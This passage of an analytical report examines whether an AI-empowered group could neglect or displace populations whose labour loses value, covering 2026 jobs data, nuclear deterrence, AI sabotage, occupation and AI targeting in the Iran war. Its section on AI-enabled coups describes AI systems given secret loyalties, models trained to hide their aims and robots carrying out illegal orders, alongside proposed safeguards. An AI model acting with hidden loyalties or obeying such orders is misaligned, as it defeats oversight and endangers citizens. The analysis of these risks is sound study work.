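Suppose a rice farmer's work is worth $1,500 a year to the group, the farmer's upkeep costs $1,000, and the land and energy the farmer uses would earn the group $200 if used for something else. The group gains $300 a year from having the farmer there. If a machine can then do the same work for $600, the farmer's labour is worth no more than $600 to the group. Upkeep and the lost $200 still total $1,200, so keeping the farmer now costs the group $600 a year.

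That still doesn't make removal worthwhile, because the group could stop paying the upkeep. If the farmer can live on the plot's own rice, the group gives up only the $200 a year from the land. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a permanent income of that size is worth at most $4,000. That amount would have to cover the soldiers or machines, any damage they did, and any trouble the removal caused at home. If solar panels on the plot could earn $50,000 a year, the limit would rise to $1 million.

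A fall in the value of labour can explain why a group would move from extraction to neglect. For a selfish group to go on to displacement, land or energy must also become more valuable, or people must become easier to remove. An office clerk in a small flat uses little land but may depend on a large yearly payment, so the clerk is more exposed to neglect than to removal. A farmer who grows food and needs no payment is more exposed to removal, because the farm takes up a valley.

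Upkeep matters less as the economy grows. Providing $10,000 a year for each of eight billion people would take $80 trillion, which is most of what the world now produces. In a much larger economy it would be a small expense:

| Yearly output of the economy | Share needed for upkeep |
|---|---|
| $100 trillion, a little below today's | 80 percent |
| $200 trillion | 40 percent |
| $1,000 trillion | 8 percent |
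| $100,000 trillion | 0.08 percent |

The last figure is less than a third of the share of national income that rich countries gave in foreign aid in 2025. At a growth rate of 30 percent a year, far above anything a large economy has achieved, output would increase tenfold in about nine years and a thousandfold in about 26. After that much growth, even a slight reluctance to let people starve would outweigh what the dominant group could save by not supporting them.

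The table assumes that $10,000 remains an acceptable standard. People judge their income partly by what others have, and many governments define poverty relative to typical incomes. If upkeep rose in line with average output, its share would not fall. The share taken by *l* would not fall either if land values grew as fast as the economy.

It also matters how rich the group is when it stops needing workers. If machines replaced most workers when world output had only doubled, supporting everyone would take 40 percent of that output. Many voters and leaders who would gladly give 0.08 percent might refuse to give that much. The weaker population might also still be able to fight at that stage, so the group would have reason to fear it. The most dangerous period may therefore come early, after labour has lost its value but before output has grown much. Such a period would be less likely if automation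 were slow enough for growth to catch up, or if it raised output enormously from the start.

### Signs of falling demand for workers in 2026

The clearest sign that AI may be replacing labour comes from American office jobs. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and RAISE US, which helps workers adapt to AI, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. The report puts white-collar employment at about 31.9 million, about 1.5 million (4.5 percent) less than if growth had continued at its 2005 to 2019 pace (cited in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

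Employers have mostly hired fewer new people rather than dismissing existing staff. The report's researchers think AI is one possible reason, along with higher interest rates and the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom. Extending the trend from 15 years of growth gives only a rough estimate of what would have happened without AI, since office work might have slowed down anyway. The researchers' backers also have conflicting interests. Chalfant, in *Raimondo launches AI project with backing of tech giants*, reports that donors have given RAISE US more than half a billion dollars and that its supporters include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. These organisations benefit if people think AI is powerful, but not if people blame it for unemployment.

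White-collar industries have kept growing while cutting jobs. In *Rough time for office workers*, a February 2026 summary, the Burning Glass Institute notes that finance, insurance, information and professional services produce over 40 percent of American output and have been losing jobs since late 2022. Software replacing staff could explain this, but so could overhiring in 2021, since firms with too many staff can cut jobs without producing less.

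Payroll records give better evidence because they follow individual workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used monthly data up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll software company in the United States. They compared occupations more and less exposed to AI, and controlled for shocks to a whole firm, such as a fall in sales. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the more exposed occupations fell by 16 percent relative to the less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers stayed stable. Employers adjusted mainly by employing fewer young people rather than paying them less.

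The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI does the work itself rather than helping a person do it. It remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded technology firms and jobs that people can do from home. Interest rates and pandemic hiring are unlikely to explain that pattern, since they should affect a firm's junior accountants and junior managers similarly. But the finding concerns a relative decline in one age group, and the stability of experienced workers suggests that AI had not yet replaced what people learn on the job.

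Government figures also show employment falling in some occupations. Business Standard's *US starting to witness heavy job losses in occupations exposed to AI* reports on 18 occupations, with about 10 million workers, that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics identified as likely to be affected by AI. Employment in these occupations fell by 0.2 percent in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8 percent. Excluding medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing with the health care industry, employment in the group fell by 1.6 percent, the same as the year before. The number of customer service representatives fell by about 130,000, or 4.8 percent. The Bureau published its list in November 2024, after the first of those two years and halfway through the second, so declines that had already begun may have influenced its choice of occupations.

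Researchers at the University of Maryland and the jobs-data company LinkUp, however, studied 155 million American job postings going back to 2018. The North Dallas Gazette's *New Data Challenges AI Job Loss Narrative* (2026) reports that they found no evidence that AI is reducing overall demand for workers. Industries that hired more AI specialists often advertised more jobs of every kind, including jobs for new graduates. Anil Gupta, who helps lead the project, thinks AI may even favour younger workers.

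This seems to contradict the Burning Glass report, which found that in industries where AI is widespread, the entry-level share of postings was 3 to 8 percent below its average for 2021 to 2026. Much of the conflict may come from the choice of years. The Burning Glass average includes the post-pandemic boom, and the Maryland study found that the entry-level share in 2025 was higher than at any time in eight years apart from that boom. But the choice of years can't be the whole explanation, because the share hardly changed across the wider economy, which went through the same boom. Industries that hire AI specialists may also be growing for other reasons, so their extra postings don't show that AI creates jobs.

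A posting also shows only that an employer intends to hire. American employers had 214,000 more openings in October 2026 than in September. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) found some of the largest increases in fields that look vulnerable to AI, including 162,000 in finance and insurance and 108,000 in professional and business services. But the hiring rate stayed at 3.4 percent and the layoff rate at 1 percent, close to the lowest on record. One month's figures don't reverse a three-year decline, but they are evidence that employers still want office workers.

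The figures for November were just as mixed. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs when economists had expected 90,000 new ones. Unemployment fell to 4 percent, partly because 178,000 people left the workforce. Retirements and tighter immigration rules mean that the United States can now keep unemployment low with very little hiring, so a low rate is weaker evidence of demand for labour than it used to be. Hourly pay rose by 3 percent over the year, the smallest rise in almost six years. Investment in AI also raised demand for some workers, and factories and construction firms together added 21,000 jobs.

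None of these figures measures *b* directly. Output per worker can rise while each worker becomes less necessary, as when one clerk with good software does the work of three. The relevant number for a dominant group is what it would lose if the worker disappeared, which depends on the price and quality of the machine that could replace the worker. Mint's *AI impact on employment* (2026) describes a report from August 2026 in which the average price of processing text with AI had dropped by about 45 percent since May. Yet only about 22 percent of American firms used AI in July, with rates of 45 percent in the information industry and 15 percent in construction.

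American labour in 2026 is therefore still far from the lower rows of the model's table. A shortfall of 1.5 million jobs is about 1 percent of all American employment, and even if AI caused all of it, employers would still be paying for most of the work they paid for before. Because adoption has been slow, the effects could still grow much larger. The lack of layoffs is only limited reassurance, since a firm can shrink its staff by not replacing people who leave.

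The evidence is also almost entirely American. Mint treats it as an early warning for India, where technology and finance companies employ many people in similar jobs, but not as a forecast. Customer service, which had the largest loss on the American list, is one of the main services that poorer countries sell abroad, so companies that need fewer call centres in the United States may also need fewer in countries such as the Philippines.

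Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three American presidents, argues that governments should aim for full employment and not rely on cash payments to people who lose their jobs. Irwin and Brown report that he would use the gains from AI to create jobs in care, education and public services. Such jobs would give people more bargaining power with other employers, and many would meet real needs. But the jobs would protect people from a dominant group only if that group wanted the work done. A nurse who looks after the group's members can threaten to withhold care, while one who looks after people without jobs depends on the group being willing to keep paying for the work.

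## Whether the weaker side could resist, deter or catch up

People whose work has lost its value still have leverage if they can hurt the dominant group. They might threaten it with nuclear weapons or sabotage, or make their country ungovernable after a defeat. They might also end its advantage by developing AI that is almost as good. A group has a decisive advantage in the strict sense only if it can overcome all of these obstacles. But most populations have no nuclear weapons and cannot build advanced AI, so a group could dominate them while still too weak to dominate its strongest rivals.

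### What nuclear weapons protect

James Fearon, who described the commitment problem, doubts that AI will free any state from the fear of nuclear retaliation. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he points to North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy. Before 1945, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. Now it can deter an invasion by itself, because its nuclear missiles could destroy enemy cities even if its army lost every battle.

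In a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the security researcher Sam Winter-Levy said that the United States and South Korea together have a thousand times North Korea's economic power, yet can rarely make it do anything it strongly opposes. This gap is ten times the income gap Sytsma calls extreme. Faster growth alone is therefore unlikely to give a country a decisive advantage over a nuclear power.

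Fearon compares conflict between countries without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which size and strength matter most. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome can win even if it is weaker. A government usually cares most about its own survival and its territory, so nuclear weapons protect these best. They are almost useless against neglect, since nobody would believe a government that threatened nuclear war because foreigners had stopped buying its goods. They can also protect a government without helping its people, as in North Korea, one of the world's harshest dictatorships.

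### What a state would have to do to escape retaliation

A state could safely attack a nuclear power only if it destroyed nearly all of that power's nuclear weapons at once, prevented anyone from ordering a response, or shot down any missiles launched in retaliation. AI could help with each task, but the defender could take countermeasures.

| Task | How AI could help | What the other side could do |
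|---|---|---|
| Find submarines | Combine sonar, magnetic and satellite data; guide underwater drones | Use decoys, jam sensors, patrol defended waters |
| Find mobile launchers | Search satellite images for the trucks that carry missiles | Cover roads with netting, build dummy trucks, move at night |
| Stop missiles | Design cheaper interceptors; tell warheads from decoys | Build more decoys and missiles that change course; deliver bombs by other routes |
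| Disable command | Find software flaws that delay or block orders | Keep systems offline, dig deep bunkers, give orders in advance |

Submarines are probably the hardest target. They can stay underwater for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar. Some are so quiet that they have collided with one another. Winter-Levy says that one submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed just one could lose many cities. The US Navy tracked Soviet submarines well for part of the Cold War, when they had to pass through narrow waters near Greenland, Iceland and Britain, but never well enough to attempt a disarming strike.

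A near-perfect attack on a country's missiles may not be enough to prevent retaliation, but several imperfect methods can work well together. Suppose a country has 100 missiles with one warhead each, and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each missile. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If missile defences then stop nine out of ten surviving warheads, the chance that none gets through rises to about 90 percent.

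But the calculation assumes that failures are independent. One wrong assumption in the targeting software could spare dozens of missiles at once. Fearon stresses that nobody can test such an attack under real conditions. Its planners therefore could not reliably estimate their chances, and a leader who ordered it would be risking several cities.

Missile defence is also expensive. According to Winter-Levy, the United States may spend about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop other kinds of attack. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, and Fearon suggests that a threatened state could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's territory.

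Cutting leaders off from their weapons might not prevent retaliation either. British submarine commanders carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell them to fire if an attack has destroyed the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union had a system called Dead Hand that could trigger retaliation if an attack had killed its leaders.

Fearon concludes that AI is unlikely to make any state highly confident that a disarming strike against well-prepared nuclear forces would succeed. Many of the countermeasures are simple enough for a country without advanced AI to use. He allows one exception, an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons, but thinks such an AI would probably create several problems bigger than nuclear war.

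### Whether a large AI lead could defeat the countermeasures

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that disarming strikes are physically possible but have been too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, a country can overwhelm its rival's defences cheaply. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the rival could afford to stop every new missile. Pimpale expects a leading state to use such savings to build tens of thousands of orbital interceptors, along with satellites and underwater drones that track submarines.

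However, Pimpale forecasts that military costs will fall roughly tenfold by the mid-2030s, and the example requires a hundredfold fall. A tenfold fall would only bring the interceptor's price down to the missile's. That might still be enough for a state with a much larger economy, which could match its rival's spending and have plenty of money left.

Even a tenfold fall in costs would be difficult. Pimpale cites two American rocket companies that spend 31 to 51 percent of their money on production and the rest on research and administration. If AI did all the research and administration for free, their total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold fall, production costs would also have to drop by roughly 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale argues that much of the production spending actually goes to engineers and testing. For example, a star tracker, which a satellite uses to work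 out which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

The speed of weapons development may matter more than its price. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* notes that the first of the US Navy's new Columbia-class submarines will take from 2020 to 2031 to build, and that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. If automated research let a rival do ten years of weapons development in one year, it could make a deterrent obsolete before its owner finished updating it.

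The rival would still have to build and launch its satellites and interceptors, and other countries would see this and could put up netting and make dummy trucks in the meantime. Winter-Levy points out that better analysis of data a state already collects would be much harder to notice. A government could learn to find its enemy's launchers with new software alone, and the enemy might not know it needed to hide them better.

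Moral reluctance to launch a disarming strike could also weaken. Planners used to expect the fallout to kill tens of millions of people. Pimpale argues that very accurate missiles with small warheads could reduce this to tens of thousands, a number that governments have accepted in other wars. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its nuclear monopoly, but its leaders never had the option of a disarming strike with so few expected deaths.

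Rendall and colleagues criticise Fearon for seeming to discount superintelligence because nobody can say what it would be able to do. They argue that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely, as viruses were before modern medicine. They compare people who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a good argument against being certain that deterrence will last, but it gives no reason to think that any particular method of attack would work.

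Fearon's view is therefore much more convincing if AI speeds up weapons development moderately and other nuclear powers respond within a few years than if one state gets decades ahead before anyone reacts. Fear of such a lead is dangerous even if the lead never comes. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, warns that nuclear powers worried about losing their weapons would have to take ambiguous signs of an attack more seriously. They might also let lower-ranking officers launch missiles, which would make a disarming strike harder and an accidental war more likely.

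### Sabotage before the lead becomes decisive

A rival that expected to lose its deterrent could attack the leader's AI programme first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this threat Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. They describe a ladder of possible attacks:

- spying on the project
- secretly corrupting its data or slowing its training
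- openly attacking the cooling or power of its data centres with computer code
- bombing the data centres
- threatening other targets or widening the war

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the great powers can already disable one another's attempts at AI dominance. Nobody can defend a data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles, and building one deep underground would take three to five times as long. If every government expects its rivals to disable any such attempt, none has much reason to make one.

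*The Manhattan Trap* also argues that racing to build superintelligence invites attack. If superintelligence would let its owner defeat a nuclear power, other nuclear powers have good reason to stop the leader from building it, perhaps with a limited strike that they hope will not lead to total war. Good security would keep rivals from catching up by stealing the leader's work, but it would also give them more reason to use force. The leader could avoid this danger only if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, failed to see how far it had got, or thought they could win the race themselves. For rivals to think they could win, the race would have to be so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety.

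Governments may have less foresight and military reach than these arguments assume. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, gives reasons to doubt that the threat of sabotage is credible. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Their intelligence about each other's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack.

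Rendall and colleagues also have doubts. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and cyberattacks might not be enough to stop it. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, but they don't rule it out. The United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might take that risk again if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. The risk of war is greater because so many advanced chips come from Taiwan, whose status China and the United States already dispute.

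Sabotage would probably be better at delaying a lead than preventing one. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves do not expect the standoff to last for decades, and Pimpale notes that attacking data centres achieves much less once the leader has trained very capable systems. The threat therefore helps a rival before it loses the race but gives it little protection afterwards. Only a few governments could carry out such sabotage.

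### Populations without a deterrent

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and somewhat less than half of humanity lives in them. Some other countries have a nuclear-armed ally, but they depend on that ally's willingness to risk its own cities. Most countries in Africa, Latin America and South-East Asia have neither. If the rice farmer lives in one of them, a dominant group would not have to deal with hidden submarines before taking the valley.

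Fearon expects AI to help armies take territory from countries without nuclear weapons, much as other new weapons have. One of his examples is Azerbaijan, whose early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, a mainly Armenian region. After Azerbaijan took the last of the region in September 2023, more than 100,000 Armenians fled, nearly the whole remaining population. A modest technological lead over a small neighbour was therefore enough to displace a population, without a decisive advantage over the world.

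Ordinary people in the leading country are no safer than those abroad. A nuclear arsenal deters foreign governments, but it does not protect citizens from a faction that has taken over their own government. They would have to rely on strikes, protests and soldiers who refuse orders.

AI might also give weak groups new ways to do harm. Fearon worries more about terrorists with AI-designed diseases than about AI-equipped armies. In principle, a desperate population could threaten to release such a disease as a deterrent, but it could easily kill its own people too. The threat would give the dominant group a strong security reason to monitor the weaker population closely or remove it.

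### Why occupation is harder than victory

An enemy can find and destroy an army's bases, vehicles and radios, but an occupier has to control, every day for years, people who wear ordinary clothes and live among their neighbours. It also needs some of them to run the trains, collect taxes and report bombs. Anyone who dislikes the occupation can resist by doing these jobs badly.

Military planners often use a rule of thumb of 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants. By that rule, controlling Iran, which has about 90 million people, would take about 1.8 million soldiers or police, more than the roughly 1.3 million people in the active US armed forces. People under occupation also usually care more about their country than the occupier's voters do, and they can win by holding out until those voters lose patience, as the Taliban did in Afghanistan.

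AI could greatly reduce the human work an occupation requires. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* reports that 20 American soldiers with AI did work in exercises that had taken 2,000 people during the Iraq war. Their work was mostly finding targets, but similar software could follow phones, faces and cars, and robots could guard roads and search buildings. If each soldier could do the policing work of ten, the force needed for a country like Iran would fall to 180,000. The occupier would also lose fewer soldiers, which would weaken one of the main reasons voters turn against an occupation.

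Surveillance can still create enemies if it flags innocent people. Suppose that 1 percent of a population of 10 million, or 100,000 people, belong to a resistance movement, and that software correctly identifies 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. The occupier's list would contain 90,000 members and 99,000 innocent people. Arresting everyone on it could drive many of the innocent people's relatives into the movement. If the software wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent, the number of innocent people on the list would fall to 9,900, so better AI could make repression more precise as well as cheaper.

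Refusing to cooperate works best against an occupier that needs people's effort, since nurses and engineers can resist by working slowly. It does little for people who live beside a mine that the occupier's robots can run.

### What the war on Iran has shown

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that within 24 hours they had struck more than 1,000 targets and killed the country's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. After a month they had struck 13,000. The American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images and other intelligence to help commanders choose targets.

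Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post report, states that Maven and Anthropic's Claude model proposed hundreds of targets during preparations for the strikes, gave their exact coordinates and ranked them by importance. They also analysed the results of the strikes. One person familiar with the system said that it had reduced weeks of planning to decisions made almost in real time.

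Iran's resistance is evidence against a claim by Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, reported in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), that a system which cuts the time between finding and destroying a target from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. Nearly nine months after the first strikes, O'Connor reports, Khamenei's son led the country and it was still attacking American forces in the region, as well as the few oil tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz, which was in effect under blockade. American support for the war was falling, and President Trump and Vice President Vance both acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to their party's defeat in the November elections.

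Steven Feldstein, a former American official whom O'Connor interviewed, thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Software that finds targets doesn't determine whether destroying them will make a government surrender. After three weeks, the American campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, well below the first day's total. By then the limit was probably the supply of aircraft, weapons or worthwhile targets, since the software could generate many more targets a day.

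Faster decisions also leave less time to notice mistakes. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. O'Connor describes reports that attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must still know when to question a machine's advice. People who have lost relatives to such a mistake may be harder to govern later, even if the strike had no effect on the battle.

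The US war with Iran is good evidence that AI-assisted forces can quickly find and hit targets in a large country without nuclear weapons. It is also evidence that such strikes don't reliably force a government to give in. It is much weaker evidence about occupation, because the United States never tried to govern Iranian cities with AI surveillance and robots. The American advantage was also far from decisive, since Iran could still attack ships and bases. A group that could prevent those attacks would take away most of Iran's leverage, and many weak countries don't have a strait they could close.

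### How far behind the followers are

At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies and trail the leading American models by some months. That comparison covers only publicly available models. Axios reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, so the real gap may be larger, though Chinese companies may also have unreleased models.

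The United States is trying to slow China down by limiting its access to chips. Chinese companies can avoid a ban on imports by using data centres in other countries, and some have flown suitcases of hard drives abroad to do so. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

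The rule could have a large effect. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. But such a rule only works if officials can tell who is using a distant data centre, and Perry World House notes that companies already hide this. American policy has also been inconsistent. Rendall and colleagues point out that the government has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for instance by allowing conditional sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China.

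### Copying and compounding

Whether a lag of some months matters depends on how fast the leader is improving. If the leader's capabilities grow by a fraction *g* each year and a follower is always *L* years behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of

(1 + g)ᴸ

Here "capabilities" could mean any useful quantity, such as the amount of research a country's AI can do or the number of drones its factories can make.

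| Leader's growth | Lead over a follower 6 months behind | Lead over a follower 2 years behind |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent a year | 1.02 times | 1.1 times |
| Doubling every year | 1.4 times | 4 times |
| Tenfold every year | 3.2 times | 100 times |

With growth of 5 percent a year, a country could be 14 years behind and still have half of the leader's capabilities. If capabilities grew tenfold every year, it would have to stay within four months of the leader to do the same. A follower that copied every advance two years later would progress rapidly in absolute terms but might still be unable to defend itself.

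Espionage can shorten the lag. Perry World House mentions a reported hack of OpenAI in 2023 and the reported theft of trade secrets from Google by a Chinese national in 2024. A thief who copied a finished model could skip years of research at very little cost. The leader can tighten security, but *The Manhattan Trap* warns that constant surveillance may drive away talented researchers, and that moving the whole project to a few secure sites would make it easier to destroy.

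A country that stole the leader's AI model would still need chips to run it. With a tenth of the leader's computing power, it could run only about a tenth as many copies, so it would do less research and fall behind again. It would have to keep stealing new models while the leader used its own AI to improve security. Theft would therefore help a country that already has many chips, such as China, much more than a poor country.

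Compounding may also slow down. If the leader reached a limit set by physics, energy or materials, a follower two years behind would reach it two years later. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that gradual improvements usually spread across borders, and that a country can stay competitive without being first. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware. A leader that wanted a lasting advantage would have to use its lead to stop others from catching up, for example by destroying their data centres or controlling the supply of chips.

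A state that is behind in AI may not need to catch up to be safe from invasion. Fearon guesses that once several states have advanced AI, it will help defenders more than attackers, because attacking troops have to cross open ground where drones and sensors can find them. A country with half of its enemy's capabilities might hold its borders. It would be less safe from missiles and cyberattacks, which don't require troops to cross that ground.

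The rice farmer's country will probably never train an advanced model, but it can download an open-weight one and could use it to find flaws in its own software or guide cheap drones. To stay current, it would need a company abroad to keep publishing new versions, and a dominant group could forbid that. The downloaded model would keep running, but if the leader's capabilities grew tenfold a year, that model would be a hundred times behind after two years.

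## Who would hold the advantage and what would restrain them

If nobody outside the dominant group can stop it, the weaker population depends on people inside the group who might refuse to cooperate. Even a dictator can't control a country alone. Soldiers have to clear the streets, clerks have to draw up arrest lists, and drivers have to deliver fuel. Any of them can refuse, work slowly or warn somebody.

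### What happens when people refuse

The political scientists Stephan and Chenoweth, in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. They counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its stated aim within two years of ending and visibly contributed to that result. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. Stephan and Chenoweth argue that unarmed campaigns attract more people, and that soldiers and officials take less risk in siding with a movement that isn't trying to kill them.

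They also found that the odds of a nonviolent campaign succeeding, meaning the ratio of successes to failures, were 46 times higher if the security forces stopped carrying out orders on a large scale. If campaigns without such defections had one success for every two failures, those with defections would have 23 successes for every failure, raising the chance of success from 33 to 96 percent.

The true effect could be much smaller. The estimate comes from only 94 campaigns, and soldiers may change sides because they see that the government is about to fall. The data also leave out many movements that governments crushed at the start, which makes unarmed resistance look more effective than it is. Security forces defected in only about half of the successful nonviolent campaigns. In the others, officials, workers or business owners may have been decisive.

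East Timor's weak population gained influence inside a much stronger country. Indonesia invaded in 1975, and by 1980 its army had destroyed most of the armed resistance and killed nearly a third of the population. From 1988 young East Timorese organised peaceful protests instead. In 1991 Indonesian soldiers killed more than 200 people in a funeral procession, and a British film-maker recorded the killings. The campaigners then worked with Indonesian students, lawyers and opposition leaders against President Suharto, whose government oppressed them too. After Suharto fell in 1998, a new president allowed a referendum, and almost 80 percent of voters chose independence.

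Indonesia could manage without East Timorese workers, so the campaigners gained leverage by finding allies among Indonesians, whom the government did need. Foreign pressure also helped, but a group with a decisive advantage could ignore it. Stephan and Chenoweth warn that differences in language, religion and culture can reduce a movement's leverage over its opponents. The office clerk, who may have cousins in the army, is therefore better placed to gain leverage than the rice farmer abroad.

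Civil resistance has become less effective since then. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) reports that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns peaked at 65 percent in the 1990s and has been below 34 percent since 2010. Violent campaigns did even worse, at 8 percent. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab, which counts only mass movements demanding democracy, finds that about 90 percent of those since 2010 were defeated.

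Governments have learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence, but Chenoweth puts more weight on changes in the movements themselves. The average campaign in the 1990s involved 2.7 percent of the population at its peak, compared with only 1.3 percent after 2010. Recent movements also rely more on marches and less on general strikes, which do more to disrupt a government. If Chenoweth is right, better organisation could reverse part of the decline, at least while governments still need workers.

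People's refusal to obey often depends on someone else refusing first. In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments in the early 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give a stranger what looked like increasingly severe electric shocks. In one version, 26 of 40 men continued to the maximum of 450 volts. When two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to go on, only 4 of 40 continued to the maximum. Some participants may have guessed that the shocks were fake, but the difference between the two versions suggests that disobedience spreads. A soldier who served only alongside obedient machines would have no such example to follow.

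### How AI could replace the people who might refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. The AI systems it considers would surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning and hacking. It identifies three risk factors: AI workers that are openly loyal to one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

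Open loyalty to a head of state could arise without a plot. In one scenario, an army facing a dangerous rival hurries to replace soldiers with robots. The designers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state but don't specify which takes priority when they conflict. The robots then carry out some illegal orders that many soldiers would have refused. The army wouldn't have to be fully automated, because a small force can take power if the rest of the army doesn't resist. About 60 soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

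The head of an AI company could also tell its AI researchers to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him or her. Those systems would pass the loyalty on to the ones they designed, including some that an army might later buy. Davidson and colleagues thought in 2025 that this would be very hard to do unnoticed with the AI of the time. But researchers had already trained models to conceal their aims. In one test, teams that could examine a model's training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not.

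Exclusive access matters most if AI starts to improve itself quickly. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that better software alone will bring as much progress as three ordinary years in the first four months after AI takes over AI research. A company that kept its newest system to itself for four months could then be as far ahead as ChatGPT was of GPT-2, a much weaker model from about three years earlier. Within the company, executives might keep the best systems for themselves once they no longer needed human researchers.

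Replacing human commanders with copies of one AI model could make a coup easier, because the copies would probably all decide the same way. Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance that all 20 cooperate is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 percent. If copies of one model with the same 20 percent chance of refusing hold all 20 posts, the chance rises to about 80 percent. With three independently built models, it would be 0.8³, or about 51 percent. A single model would have to refuse 99 percent of the time to protect the country as well as the 20 people did. Real commanders influence one another, so they protect it less well than this calculation suggests.

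Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards against each danger:

| Danger | Safeguards | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to one leader | Train AI to follow the law and refuse to help with coups; divide control of military AI among several officials | The law may be unclear in a constitutional crisis, and commanders may not want machines that refuse orders |
| Hidden loyalty | Give outside auditors the training data and code; have several people review changes; buy military AI from more than one company | Auditors with weaker AI may miss what a leading company has hidden |
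| Exclusive access | Share powerful systems with employees, auditors and legislators from every major party; log how executives use them | Wider access also gives terrorists and foreign spies more opportunities |

A leader strong enough to attempt a coup could remove the safeguards first. Davidson and colleagues accept this risk but argue that one person would find some safeguards hard to remove. For example, a government can't rewrite its contract with an AI company without the company's agreement. They also think many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, so even safeguards that a determined plotter could defeat might prevent most attempts. That seems reasonable for a president who drifts into abusing power, but less so for one who has planned a coup for years.

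Safety can also be a reason to concentrate control. A single national project might be easier to protect from spies, and would not have to race against domestic rivals. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge these benefits but recommend avoiding a single project unless other risks make it necessary. Such a project would leave the army with only one AI supplier, and nobody outside the project would know enough to check its work.

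### The gap between internal and public models

AI companies already use models that nobody else can. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased system called Model 2, which its staff used heavily for coding and producing data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Model 2 was noticeably better at many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than the one Anthropic had made earlier in the year. Anthropic said it routinely trains experimental models it doesn't intend to release.

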